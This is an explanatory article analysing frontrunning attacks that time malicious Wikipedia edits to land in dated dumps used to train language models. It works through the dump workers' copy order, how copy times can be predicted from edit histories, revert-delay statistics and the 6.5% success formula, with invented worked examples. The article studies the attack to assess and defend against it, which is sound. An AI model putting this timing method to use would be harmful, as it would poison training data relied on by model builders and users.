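# Timing attacks that poison Wikipedia snapshots used for model training

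## How Wikipedia becomes training data, and where timing comes in

Frontrunning poisoning is an attack on the training data of machine-learning models. An attacker makes a malicious edit to a publicly editable page and times it to be live when a curator copies the page into a dataset. Editors may revert the edit minutes later, but it remains in the copy. The name comes from finance, where a front-runner trades ahead of an order he knows is coming. Wikipedia is the standard example because many language models train on dated copies of it, which the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation makes on a public schedule.

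Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, though this figure depends heavily on their assumptions. They made no edits themselves, and at the time they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

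### From the live page to the model

Whenever someone edits a Wikipedia article, the software stores the new text as a revision with a time stamp, and readers see the latest one. A revert is an edit that undoes earlier edits. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* defines it as returning the page, or part of it, to a previous version, whatever tool the editor uses. The earlier revisions are not erased. The most common kind of revert, according to the Wikimedia research page *Research:Revert*, creates a new revision that exactly matches an older one, so the bad text stays in the history between good versions.

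Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so the Wikimedia Foundation offers snapshots instead. A snapshot, or dump, is a dated copy of a wiki's pages that is published for download and not changed afterwards. Although a snapshot has a single date, its articles are copied at different times, because no program can read millions of articles at once. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English snapshots in 2022, each took nearly a day to make, with several programs copying different articles in parallel. Each article i has its own copy time, t_i, and two articles in the same snapshot can be copied many hours apart. A snapshot may include an edit made to one article at noon but miss an edit made to another at eleven that morning.

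Most people who want the text need only one revision of each article. Wikipedia's *Database download* page lists a file that contains only current revisions, without talk or user pages, and labels it "this is probably what you want". This file takes up more than 19 gigabytes compressed and 86 unpacked, whereas the files with every revision run to several terabytes. A model builder who follows that advice gets only the revision of each article that was live at t_i. The file doesn't show whether an editor removed the text five minutes later.

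Model builders then clean the snapshot text. It is stored as wikitext, the source code of each page, which includes markup for links, tables and references. Model builders strip out this markup themselves or use a version that someone else has stripped. For instance, the Python library textacy supplies Wikimedia articles as plain text with their titles and page numbers. Cleaning removes brackets and templates but leaves a false sentence in good English unchanged.

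Builders who combine many sources usually filter the text as well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) fairly criticize early work on poisoning for largely ignoring what happens to poisoned text between collection and training. They simulated planting short question-and-answer texts in the comment sections of web pages, then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. These filters apply rules about length and repetition, check that the page is in English, and score its quality with a classifier. Of the pages whose planted text had survived extraction, 5.5% passed. With the pages' original comments in place, 7.2% passed, so the filters mostly rejected pages that they would have rejected without the planted text.

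A Wikipedia article would probably fare much better than a random web page because it is long, orderly prose, though Graf and colleagues did not run that comparison. Some builders also have a model paraphrase documents before training, which is more selective in what it blocks. In the same study, paraphrasing removed the effect of odd strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. The 6.5% estimate is a share of articles in the snapshot, before any of this processing.

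Whatever remains goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The builder cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers, and mixes them with tokens from other sources. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the model's internal values after every batch to improve its predictions slightly. Wikipedia's share of the mixture varies widely between models. Removing a bad document afterwards is hard, and Graf and colleagues note that a builder who discovers poison in pretraining data may have to retrain the model from scratch.

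### Why a successful revert can come too late

Data poisoning means placing text or images in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. By 2023 there was a very large literature on it, and some experiments had succeeded by corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training examples. Carlini and colleagues observed that nearly all of this work assumed the attacker could already alter the dataset, and they asked how an attacker would gain that ability. On Wikipedia, the obvious obstacle is that editors remove vandalism quickly.

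Reverting a bad edit adds a new revision to the live site but doesn't change a snapshot that already contains the edit. Suppose a vandal changes an article at 10:00, the snapshot program reads it at 10:04, and a volunteer reverts the change at 10:09. The revert delay, the time between the bad edit and its revert, is nine minutes. A reader who opens the page at 10:10 sees nothing wrong, but anyone who downloads that snapshot, even years later, gets the vandal's text. The next snapshot will have the correct text if the revert stands, so the attack spoils one dated copy, and the harm depends on who builds a model from it.

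Move the edit and the result changes. If the vandal strikes at 9:50 and the volunteer is equally quick, the revert lands at 9:59 and the program copies a clean page. An edit at 10:05 misses the snapshot altogether. With a nine-minute revert delay, only an edit between 9:55 and 10:04 gets in. Carlini and colleagues state this in general form. Let Δ be the time that it takes to detect and undo a bad edit, and let e_i be the time of the edit to article i. The edit ends up in the snapshot when

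t_i − Δ ≤ e_i ≤ t_i.

Suppose there is one snapshot in thirty days, or 43,200 minutes. If an attacker does not know t_i and edits at a random moment, an edit that is reverted after nine minutes has about a 1 in 4,800 chance of being in the snapshot. An attacker who knows t_i exactly can edit just before it, and the snapshot will include the edit unless it is reverted instantly.

### Three conditions that must hold together

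The attack relies on attackers being able to predict when an article will be copied, moderators taking time to revert malicious edits, and nobody correcting the snapshot after it is published. If any of these conditions is missing, the attack fails or depends on luck.

Copy times were predictable in 2022 because the snapshot programs copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and the Foundation published the progress of each run. According to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public engineering tracker, engineers set out in 2025 to move the snapshots to a new data pipeline and switch off the old one. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now labels the older XML dumps as deprecated and directs users to the newer exports. The 2022 measurements were made on the old system, so they don't show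 how predictable the new one is.

Moderation takes time because Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most pages and relies on people and bots to check the result. Earlier research that Carlini and colleagues cite put the average delay at a few minutes, but their own data contain many reverts that took far longer. If somebody approved every edit before it went live, Δ would be zero and timing would not help an attacker. Frontrunning matters for edits that editors would recognise as bad, because an edit nobody objects to stays up and enters every later snapshot regardless of timing.

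In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 lasting edits, all sourced and within Wikipedia's rules, by a volunteer group that adds material on animal welfare. (Gnauck belongs to the group.) In one experiment they trained a small language model further on the added passages. Its perplexity on animal-welfare text, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 11.9 to 8.4, while its predictions of unrelated Wikipedia text did not improve. They conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its subject. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can pick up the emphasis of ordinary encyclopedia prose from about a hundred short passages, because they gave the model the passages directly, with no snapshot or competing mass of pretraining text in between.

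The remaining condition, that nobody corrects the published snapshot, holds because researchers want a fixed file that they can name by date and download again. Model builders don't have to use a snapshot. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, also sells a stream of every change as it happens, and a builder who used it to keep a copy up to date would receive the 10:09 revert. The static file has the page as it stood at 10:04, before the revert.

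### What the attacker can do, and what everyone else does

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker is an outsider with little skill and little money who can change a small number of pages for a short time. Security researchers call such assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do a threat model. The attacker knows which pages the dataset covers, because the curator publishes that, but has no inside knowledge and cannot add pages to the dataset or remove them. Carlini and colleagues also rule out breaking into websites and tampering with network traffic, reasoning that these could only make the attack easier. On Wikipedia, the attacker can therefore only edit pages, as any visitor can.

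The threat model assumes that everyone except the attacker is honest. The curator publishes the same files to all, and the model builder downloads them. The only weakness is that the curator's side needs time Δ to notice a bad change. Treating Δ as one number is a simplification, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, because review is slower on articles that editors rarely visit and in languages with few moderators. The threat model also leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person may edit and its power to block addresses. These hardly affect a single edit, but they would greatly hinder any plan to poison thousands of articles at once.

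In this threat model, an attack succeeds if a model trained on the altered dataset gives the attacker's preferred result for some chosen input. Carlini and colleagues did not test this for Wikipedia, since they trained no model on a poisoned snapshot. Their findings cover only whether bad edits can get into a snapshot. They worked from public records of past edits and snapshots, because planting bad edits to see how long they lasted would have harmed the volunteers who clean them up. They disclosed the analysis to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out.

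The paper also describes split-view poisoning, which works on datasets that nobody distributes as finished files. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions, and each model builder downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in 2023. The buyer controls the addresses for as long as they keep paying, so they don't need to know when anyone will download from them, whereas a Wikipedia vandal's edit may last only minutes and has to be timed to the moment of copying. Maintainers can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if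 the file does, so that builders can discard any image that no longer matches. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records that engineers added hashes to the newer snapshot files too, which lets a builder check that a download is the file the Foundation published. This check doesn't stop frontrunning, because the bad edit is in the text before anyone computes the hash.

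## Predicting when each article is copied

Knowing the date of a snapshot does not help an attacker much. A bad edit made at a random moment on the day of copying and lasting nine minutes has only about a 1 in 160 chance of being in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could estimate the copy time t_i of each article from public records.

### The snapshot routine in 2022

English Wikipedia's snapshot runs began on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Every article has a numerical ID, and older articles have lower IDs. The snapshot software sorted the articles by ID, split the list into n consecutive ranges, and assigned each range to a separate program called a worker. The workers ran in parallel, each reading its articles in ascending order of ID without waiting for the others.

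Carlini and colleagues do not give a value for n. According to Wikimedia's *Data dumps/FAQ*, the English job ran in 27 pieces. The server had 32 processor cores, but some jobs failed when engineers ran 32 at once, and 27 left room for other work. Parts of the FAQ date from 2016, so the number may have changed by 2022. For other large wikis, such as the German and French ones, MediaWiki's guide *SQL/XML Dumps/Running a dump job* gives settings for six parallel processes, as of December 2020.

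The ranges did not contain equal numbers of articles. Old articles have far more revisions than new ones, so engineers put fewer of them in each range to make the ranges take about the same time to process. In the 2020 settings for Arabic Wikipedia, the first of the six ranges has about 341,000 pages and the fifth has about 2 million. Two workers in the same run could therefore process articles at quite different rates.

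Each run also had two stages. The first wrote "stub" files, which list every page and its revisions with time stamps and sizes but leave out the text. The second, which took most of the time, added the text of each listed revision. So the first stage determines which revision of an article gets into the snapshot, and t_i is the moment when that stage reads the article. If an editor reverts a bad edit after the first stage has listed it, the second stage still adds the bad text, even hours later. Carlini and colleagues do not separate the two stages, but their figure of nearly a day for a snapshot presumably refers to the first.

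### The sawtooth

The routine is visible in the edit records. Carlini and colleagues plotted each edit made around the snapshot of 1 June 2022 as a point, with article ID on the horizontal axis and edit time on the vertical axis. They coloured an edit blue if the snapshot contained it and orange if it did not.

The boundary between the blue and orange points has a sawtooth shape. It slopes upwards across each worker's range of article IDs, because the worker reaches the higher IDs later, and drops back down where the next worker's range begins. If the software had copied every article at the same instant, the boundary would be level.

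The plot also gives some support to the prediction's two assumptions. The first is that each worker reads its articles in order. If workers had jumped around, blue and orange points would be mixed near the boundary, but a clear line divides them. The second is that each worker keeps a steady pace, which would make the sloping edges straight, and they are almost perfectly so. They can't be exactly straight because a worker that has to list all of an article's revisions should need longer for an article with many revisions than for one with few. The article on George W. Bush, for example, had 46,013 revisions in August 2016, according to Wikimedia. Over many thousands of articles, such delays seem mostly to even out.

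### From edit records to copy times

Snapshot files do not show when a worker read each article. Carlini and colleagues worked out the copy times of a finished snapshot in three steps, using Wikipedia's complete public list of edits, which gives the exact time of each.

They began with single articles. Let a_i be the time of the last edit to article i that is in the snapshot, and b_i the time of the first edit that is missing from it. The worker must have read the article between the two:

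a_i ≤ t_i < b_i.

This is certain but often useless, because many articles go days without an edit, and an interval of several days is too wide to identify the hour when an article was copied.

The next step narrows the interval with the help of other articles in the same worker's range. Suppose the snapshot contains an edit that someone made to article 500 at 10:15. The worker can't have read article 500 before 10:15, and since it reads in order, it can't have read article 501 or any later article before 10:15 either. The same reasoning works from the other side. If an edit made to article 600 at 10:50 is missing, the worker had finished with article 600 by 10:50, and so with every article before it. For each article, then,

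low_i = the latest a_j among all articles j ≤ i in the range,

high_i = the earliest b_j among all articles j ≥ i in the range,

and t_i lies between low_i and high_i. A busy article thus helps to date all the quiet ones around it. Neither bound ever falls as the IDs rise, which fits a worker that only moves forward.

This leaves an interval for each article, but a prediction needs a single time. Carlini and colleagues fitted a straight line through each worker's intervals, with article ID on one axis and time on the other. The line gives an estimated copy time for every article in the range, including those nobody had edited for months. Each worker needs its own line because each starts at the beginning of the run and moves at its own rate.

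### Four invented articles

Suppose a worker's range includes four articles with the IDs 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000, and the worker copied them at 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00. Outsiders don't know these times. They have only the edit list and the finished snapshot, which give the second and third columns of this table.

| Article | Last edit in the snapshot | First edit missing from it | Interval after narrowing | Midpoint | Time on the line | Real copy time |
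|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 09:40 | 08:00, two days later | 09:40–11:20 | 10:30 | 10:18 | 10:00 |
| 2000 | 18:00, the day before | 11:20 | 09:40–11:20 | 10:30 | 11:06 | 11:00 |
| 3000 | 11:30 | 15:00 | 11:30–13:30 | 12:30 | 11:54 | 12:00 |
| 4000 | 09:10 | 13:30 | 11:30–13:30 | 12:30 | 12:42 | 13:00 |

Based only on the edits to article 2000, the worker could have read it at any time from 18:00 on the previous day to 11:20, a span of more than seventeen hours. But the snapshot contains the 09:40 edit to article 1000, so the worker read article 1000 after 09:40 and article 2000 later still. This narrows the span to an hour and forty minutes. For article 1000, its own edits give a lower bound of 09:40 but an upper bound two days away. The 11:20 edit to article 2000 is missing from the snapshot, so the worker had read article 2000 by then, and article 1000 before it. Similarly, the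 13:30 edit to article 4000 lowers the upper bound for article 3000, and the 11:30 edit to article 3000 raises the lower bound for article 4000.

Carlini and colleagues describe the third step only as a linear fit to the intervals. The table uses the simplest version, the line that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the intervals' midpoints. This line rises by 48 minutes for every thousand IDs, whereas the worker really took 60. Each midpoint is 30 minutes away from the real copy time, while the times on the line are off by 18, 6, 6 and 18 minutes, an average of 12. The line is more accurate because it uses the worker's steady pace, which can't be worked out from a single interval. A line fitted to four articles is still crude, and a real worker's range has many thousands.

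### Carrying the times over to the next run

These steps date a snapshot that already exists, which is too late for an attacker. To get from there to the next snapshot, Carlini and colleagues relied on how alike the runs were. The workers went through the articles in the same order and at nearly the same pace each time, so an article that a worker read ten hours into one run would come up about ten hours into the next. Write t_0 for the start of the new run, t_0,prev for the start of the previous one, and t_i,prev for the article's copy time in the previous one. Then

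t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev).

The part in brackets is the article's offset, or how long after the start of the run it was copied. The attacker takes t_i,prev from the fitted line and the two start times from the Foundation's progress reports.

The formula assumes an ordinary run. An article created after the previous run has no earlier copy time to carry over. Such articles get the highest IDs, so they end up in the last piece, which grows from run to run. Interruptions could cause larger prediction errors. Engineers divided the files into pieces partly so that they could rerun any piece that failed, and MediaWiki's guide includes options for restarting a job partway through. If the first stage of a run stopped and restarted, the articles after the break would all be copied later than their offsets suggest. Carlini and colleagues do not examine interrupted runs.

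The method also works better when the system changes less between runs. In 2022, the runs on the 1st and 20th were less than three weeks apart, but the Wikimedia Foundation now describes its snapshots as monthly.

### Two errors

An estimate made this way can be wrong because the line doesn't match the old run's copy times or because the new run doesn't repeat the old one. Carlini and colleagues measured these two errors separately.

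To bound the line's error, they measured the distance from each article's estimated time in the old run to the farther end of its interval. The real copy time lies somewhere in the interval, so the real error can't be larger than this distance, which averaged 27 minutes over all articles.

This figure is an upper bound, and the real error may be much smaller. By the same measure, the four invented articles score 62, 86, 96 and 72 minutes, an average of 79, although the line is only 12 minutes off on average. The scores are higher because the measure also depends on the width of the interval. Even an estimate in the exact middle of an interval scores half the interval's width, so the intervals in the 2022 data were on average no more than 54 minutes wide, which is narrow for a process that takes nearly a day.

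The researchers used the earlier snapshot to predict when each article would be copied in the next one. Once the later snapshot existed, they applied the line method to it and compared the results with their predictions. Most predictions were correct to within roughly 30 minutes.

Workers tended to reach articles earlier than predicted because runs sped up slightly over time, for reasons that Carlini and colleagues do not give. If an article came up ten hours into one run and the next run was 2% faster, the worker would arrive twelve minutes early. Early arrivals are worse for an attacker than late ones, because an edit made after the worker has passed always misses the snapshot, while one made a little too soon may still be live when the worker arrives. Carlini and colleagues correct for this bias when they estimate how many articles an attacker could reach.

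The paper's predicted copy times tend to be too late according to its text, but too early according to the caption of its error chart. The text must be right, since a faster run reaches every article before its predicted time.

To judge the whole prediction, one has to put the two errors together. If s_i is the time that the line gives for article i in the new run, and t̂_i is the prediction, then

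|t̂_i − t_i| ≤ |t̂_i − s_i| + |s_i − t_i|.

The first term on the right is the error of roughly 30 minutes, and the second is the error of at most 27 minutes. Carlini and colleagues add them and conclude that an attacker could time an edit to within one hour, on average, of the true copy time. Adding them tends to overstate the error, because the two errors will sometimes cancel and 27 minutes is a maximum. But the 30-minute figure applies to most articles and is not an average, so the one-hour figure is approximate, and the prediction will have been further off for some articles.

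The paper's measurements show that an attacker can predict when any article will be copied to within tens of minutes, not "down to the minute" as the paper claims elsewhere.

### Estimates without a true time to check them

Carlini and colleagues did not know when a worker read an article, so neither test compares a prediction with the true time. This affects the two figures differently.

If the workers read in order, the intervals behind the 27-minute figure come from the record and require no guess about pace. But Carlini and colleagues tested their line against the same intervals they had used to fit it, so the figure measures how well a straight line describes a finished run, not how well it predicts the next one. The figure also depends on how often people edit. On a wiki with few edits, the intervals are wide, so the upper limit on the error is high even where the line is accurate.

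The 30-minute figure does concern the next run, but it compares the prediction with a later estimate made by the same method, so any error the two share cancels out. If a worker always slowed down in the same stretch of long-edited articles, for example, the straight line might be 15 minutes off there in every snapshot. The prediction and the later estimate would then agree, and both would be 15 minutes wrong. The 27-minute figure would reflect some of this error, because the intervals in that stretch would lie to one side of the line. The two figures should therefore be read together, and the 30 minutes should not be quoted alone as the accuracy of the prediction.

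The Foundation might be able to measure the actual prediction errors if its logs recorded when each worker passed each article. Its production runs did write progress messages to a log, according to MediaWiki's guide. Carlini and colleagues report no comparison with the Foundation's records.

Even so, the central result looks sound. It assumes only that workers read articles in order and that successive runs are similar, and the 2022 data support both assumptions. An outsider could narrow the copy time of most articles from a day to about an hour. But an attacker who edits an hour early to be safe gains nothing if a volunteer reverts the edit after nine minutes, so the attack depends on how many bad edits stay up until the article is copied.

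## How long a bad edit stays up

If an attacker can time an edit only to within an hour of when the snapshot copies the page, the edit needs to stay up for about an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated the revert delay from reverts that editors had already made, without planting any edits themselves.

### Eighteen months of reverts

They collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Editors who undo a change usually say so in the edit comment, a short note attached to each revision, and tools that undo edits add such a note automatically. The researchers read samples of these comments, chose a fixed set of strings such as "rv", and counted an edit as a revert if its comment contained one of them. They then assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the delay. If someone changes an article at 14:00 and the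 next edit, at 14:20, has "rv" in its comment, the delay is 20 minutes.

About half of the reverts came within 5 minutes. Roughly 35% took more than 30 minutes, 32% more than an hour and 10% more than a day. So almost a third of these edits stayed up long enough to make up for an hour's error in timing. The 6.5% estimate uses the full distribution of these times, rather than an average.

More than nine in ten bad edits that lasted 30 minutes also lasted an hour. A description on Wikimedia Phabricator of how edits are patrolled helps explain this. Bots such as ClueBot NG undo the most blatant vandalism, often within seconds. Volunteers who watch the feed of recent changes, or a personal list of articles, catch more within minutes. An edit that gets past both stays up until somebody finds it by chance, which can take hours or years.

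According to flyingpenguin's *Wikipedia Vandalism on "Black Tom" Entry* (2022), somebody vandalized the article on the 1916 Black Tom explosion on 20 February 2022, and the article was back to normal about five minutes later. Search engines were still showing the vandalism on 4 March.

### The 2.5-hour average

Carlini and colleagues also give an average delay of 2.5 hours, which they use to judge one of their proposed defences. Elsewhere they quote an average of a few minutes from *Go ahead, vandalize*, a page by Wikipedia editors, and this is close to their median. The 2.5-hour average does not fit the other figures from the same distribution. The table shows the minimum each group of reverts can add to the mean, assuming every revert in the group came at the earliest possible moment.

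| Revert delay | Share of reverts | Least it adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 50% | 0 minutes |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 15% | 0.75 minutes |
| 30 minutes to 1 hour | 3% | 0.9 minutes |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 22% | 13.2 minutes |
| Over 1 day | 10% | 144 minutes |
| All reverts | 100% | about 159 minutes |

The slowest tenth of reverts alone add at least 2.4 hours to the mean, which brings its minimum to more than 2.5 hours, or 150 minutes. Rounding could close this gap, since the minimum drops to about 145 minutes if 9% of reverts took over a day. But the minimum is unrealistic, because it assumes each of the slowest reverts came exactly 24 hours after the edit. If they took a week on average, the mean would be nearly 17 hours.

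The paper does not explain how it calculated its average, which may leave out the slowest reverts. If reverts in the 1-hour-to-1-day group took about ten hours on average, which is plausible, the mean for all reverts made within a day would be 2.5 hours. Wikimedia's own staff often apply such a cut-off. In one project on Wikimedia Phabricator, the working definition of vandalism is an edit that another editor reverts within 12 hours. On the same site, *Baseline* (2023) uses 24 hours for a related question, and a 2026 notebook sets out to count how many reverts fall outside a 48-hour window. A cut-off makes sense for studying patrollers, but it removes the slow reverts that matter most to someone trying to get an edit into a snapshot.

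The 2.5 hours can't be a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the delays and so gives less weight to very long ones. With the percentages above, the geometric mean would be at most about 80 minutes, even if every revert in the slowest tenth had taken the full eighteen months. Engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator used a geometric mean for revert times on Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts.

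The mean is a poor summary of how long bad edits stay up. For a 2009 article in The Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia editors, one editor searched the histories of 100 random English articles for the most recent clear case of vandalism in each. He found 23 cases that somebody had corrected and two that were still there. The 23 corrected cases lasted a median of four minutes but a mean of about 124 hours, calculated from the published list of times. One case that lasted 106 days accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total, and without it the mean drops to under 14 hours.

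His explanation was that the delays follow a power law. The share of bad edits still up after a time t falls in proportion to t^(−α), where α is a constant that he put between 0.25 and 0.40. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, which in practice means that the average keeps rising as the sample grows and takes in rarer, longer cases. The 2021–22 data look much the same. Between 5 minutes and a day, the delay grows 288-fold while the share still up drops from 50% to 10%, so

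α ≈ ln 5 / ln 288 ≈ 0.28.

This estimate is a rough fit to two points, but it falls within a range estimated thirteen years earlier from a different kind of sample. The 2.5 hours is a poor measure of how long a bad edit lasts, because half of the reverts came far sooner and between 10% and 32% came later.

### Which way the errors run

The method sometimes matches a revert to the wrong edit. Suppose a vandal changes an article at 10:00, another editor corrects a comma at 10:30, and a third restores the 9:00 version at 10:35. The method records a delay of 5 minutes, but the vandalism was up for 35. Carlini and colleagues point out that this error makes delays look too short, because a revert can only undo the edit just before it or something older. The Black Tom vandal made three sets of edits, and the method would time only the last. According to *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010),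 the damaging edit usually comes directly before the revert, so most matches should be right.

Reverts without a keyword in the edit comment are missing altogether. They probably include many slow ones, since patrollers' tools write standard comments, whereas a reader who finds a false date after eight months may just correct it and write "fixed date". Restoring the old version would also erase every edit made since. Matching page content finds some reverts that have no keyword, but it would miss this correction too, because the article never returns to an earlier version. The missing reverts therefore also make the measured delays too short.

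Estimates based on reverts cover only the bad edits that editors caught, because an edit that was never reverted has no delay to measure. In the 2009 sample, two of the 25 cases were never reverted, though one reader objected that "never corrected" might mean only that the vandalism was a day old.

Other errors come from reverts that did not undo a bad edit. People often undo their own work. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) found that of 12,666 article edits by newcomers to English Wikipedia that were reverted within 48 hours, the newcomers undid 1,375 themselves, after a median of one minute. Bots also undo good edits. Early figures on Wikimedia Phabricator showed that about 10% of reverts by anti-vandalism bots were later reverted. Both kinds add short delays that don't reflect how quickly editors catch bad edits.

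Reverts between bots bias the data the other way, toward longer delays. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) reports that when one bot reverted another's edit to an English article, the median delay was 138 days and the mean was 355. It argues that delays that long are less likely to reflect real conflict. If the comment on one of these reverts contained a keyword, the revert would add a very long delay to the data even though no vandalism had occurred.

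Nobody has measured how much these errors cancel out. The measured delays are probably about right for obvious vandalism, which bots and patrollers undo with standard comments. They are probably much too short for plausible false claims, and experiments with planted errors support this.

### Planted errors and hoaxes

In an early test of Wikipedia, the professor Alexander Halavais inserted false details into articles, such as the claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

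In later tests, editors corrected errors much more slowly. In late 2007 the philosopher P. D. Magnus added invented claims to articles about well-known and lesser-known philosophers. *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson 2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes. This median can only apply to the corrected claims, because at least half were still there after two days. Magnus had tried to make his edits so that finding one would not lead an editor to the rest, but patrollers checking a user's other changes still fixed 20–25% of the claims. Halavais's errors may have disappeared together because one led editors to the others.

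False claims about famous people were not always corrected. The raw data Magnus published in *Fibs in the Wikipedia* include an invented volume of poems by Bertrand Russell, marked "Not fixed". *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results", even though both the site and its community had changed, so the older result is hard to dismiss as out of date.

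*Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015) reports that Gregory Kohs ran a longer test in 30 articles, and that 63% of his false information lasted for weeks or months. One false claim was that Ecuadorian students in three-piece suits led hikes in the Galápagos. These tests are small, and the experimenters chose the claims, so the percentages would not apply to all bad edits. The tests do show that how long an edit stays up depends heavily on what it says.

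Honest mistakes can take longer to revert than the 2021–22 distribution suggests. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the median delay was 105 minutes when someone other than the newcomer reverted the edit, and more than a fifth of all reverted edits lasted over 48 hours. Everyone in the sample had an account and had asked a volunteer mentor a question, most often about how to edit, so few were likely to be vandals. The study also identified reverts from the page history instead of the edit comments. Both sets of figures may therefore be correct, with the 2021–22 data covering mostly crude damage and Zhou and colleagues' data covering mostly well-meant edits that broke a rule.

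Entirely invented articles can last even longer. In January 2024, somebody used a language model to write an article with fake citations about Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed. Nobody noticed for ten months, according to the Hindustan Times. At the 2022 rate of two snapshots a month, the article would have been in about twenty of them, even without any attempt to time it.

Wikipedia content that becomes wrong after it is added can take years to correct. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that when a paper was retracted after an editor cited it, the median time to correct the citation was 3.68 years. The original edit was not bad, so patrollers had nothing suspicious to see in the recent changes, and correction depended on someone rereading the article and checking its sources.

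### Quiet articles and small languages

Once an edit gets past the patrollers, how long it lasts depends on who reads the article. Magnus's false claims took about twice as long to correct in the less prominent articles. An article with thousands of readers a day has many chances to be corrected, while one on a minor river may go weeks without a reader who knows anything about the river.

Figures based on page views can therefore be misleading for snapshots. A University of Minnesota group estimated from a month of page requests that a typical Wikipedia article view had a 0.37% chance of showing a damaged version, according to Wikipedia (2007). Popular articles dominate that figure because they get most of the views. A snapshot copies every article once, so rarely read articles make up a much larger share of a snapshot than of page views.

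The same problem affects revert data. The 2021–22 distribution includes hundreds of delays from an article that vandals attack every day, but only one or two from an article they attack once a year. If editors watch the frequent targets more closely, as readers of the 2009 study suggested, the distribution understates the delay on a typical article. The 2009 study avoided this by choosing articles at random. In its sample, 7 of the 23 corrected cases lasted over an hour, almost the same share as in the later data, but a sample that small could easily have missed a large difference.

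How long a bad edit stays up varies by language, partly because Wikipedia's language editions don't all have the same defences. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator lists only nine of the more than 300 editions as having their own anti-vandalism bots, including English, Spanish, French and Russian. Where there is no bot and few volunteers are awake at any given hour, less of the damage is reverted in the first minutes.

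Carlini and colleagues estimated revert delays for 35 other languages by searching edit comments for the local words for "revert" and "undo". None of them actively contributed to any Wikipedia, and they expected to have found only some of the reverts, often automated ones, so their estimated delays are probably too short. They found many of the smaller Wikipedias easier to poison than the English one, which they attribute mainly to more predictable copy times rather than slower editors.

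## What share of articles could be reached

A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it comes after the worker has copied the article. If it comes too early, an editor may revert it before the worker arrives. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the timing that works best across English Wikipedia as a whole, 6.5% of the attacker's edits would end up in the snapshot.

### The formula

The attacker starts with a predicted copy time for each article, written t̂_i for article i. The predictions tend to be late because the runs speed up slightly, so the attacker shifts every edit by the same amount, a, which Carlini and colleagues call the adjustment. The edit to article i goes in at t̂_i + a. If a is −30 minutes, every edit comes half an hour before the predicted copy time. The share of edits that get into the snapshot is then at least

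A(a) = (1/|D|) Σ_i (1 − p_rev(t̂_i + a; t_i^high)) · (1 − 1[t̂_i + a > t_i^low]).

D is the set of articles and |D| is the number of them, so the formula averages one value per article. The times t_i^low and t_i^high are the earliest and latest possible copy times of article i. The function p_rev(s; t) is the probability that editors revert an edit made at time s before time t, based on the revert delays of 2021 and 2022. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

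The factor with p_rev is the chance that the edit is still live at t_i^high. The indicator is 1 if the edit was made by t_i^low and 0 otherwise, so an article adds that chance to the sum only if its edit was in time.

Carlini and colleagues did not know the real copy times, so they counted an edit in full only if it was in place by the earliest moment the worker could have come and lasted until the latest. The worker actually read the article at a single moment in between, so A(a) is a lower bound.

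### Three invented articles

Suppose the attacker chooses a = −30 minutes and edits three articles.

| Article | Predicted copy time | Edit | Earliest possible copy time | Latest possible copy time | Time the edit must last | Value in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:30 | 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:30 | 30 minutes | 0.35 |
| B | 12:00 | 11:30 | 11:40 | 12:30 | 60 minutes | 0.32 |
| C | 14:00 | 13:30 | 13:20 | 14:10 | – | 0 |

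Article A's value is 0.35, the share of reverts that took more than 30 minutes, and article B's is 0.32, the share that took more than an hour. Article C scores zero because the worker could have read it at 13:20, ten minutes before the edit. The worker could also have read it at 14:05, when the edit might well still have been live, but the formula treats the article as already copied. The average is (0.35 + 0.32 + 0) / 3, or about 0.22.

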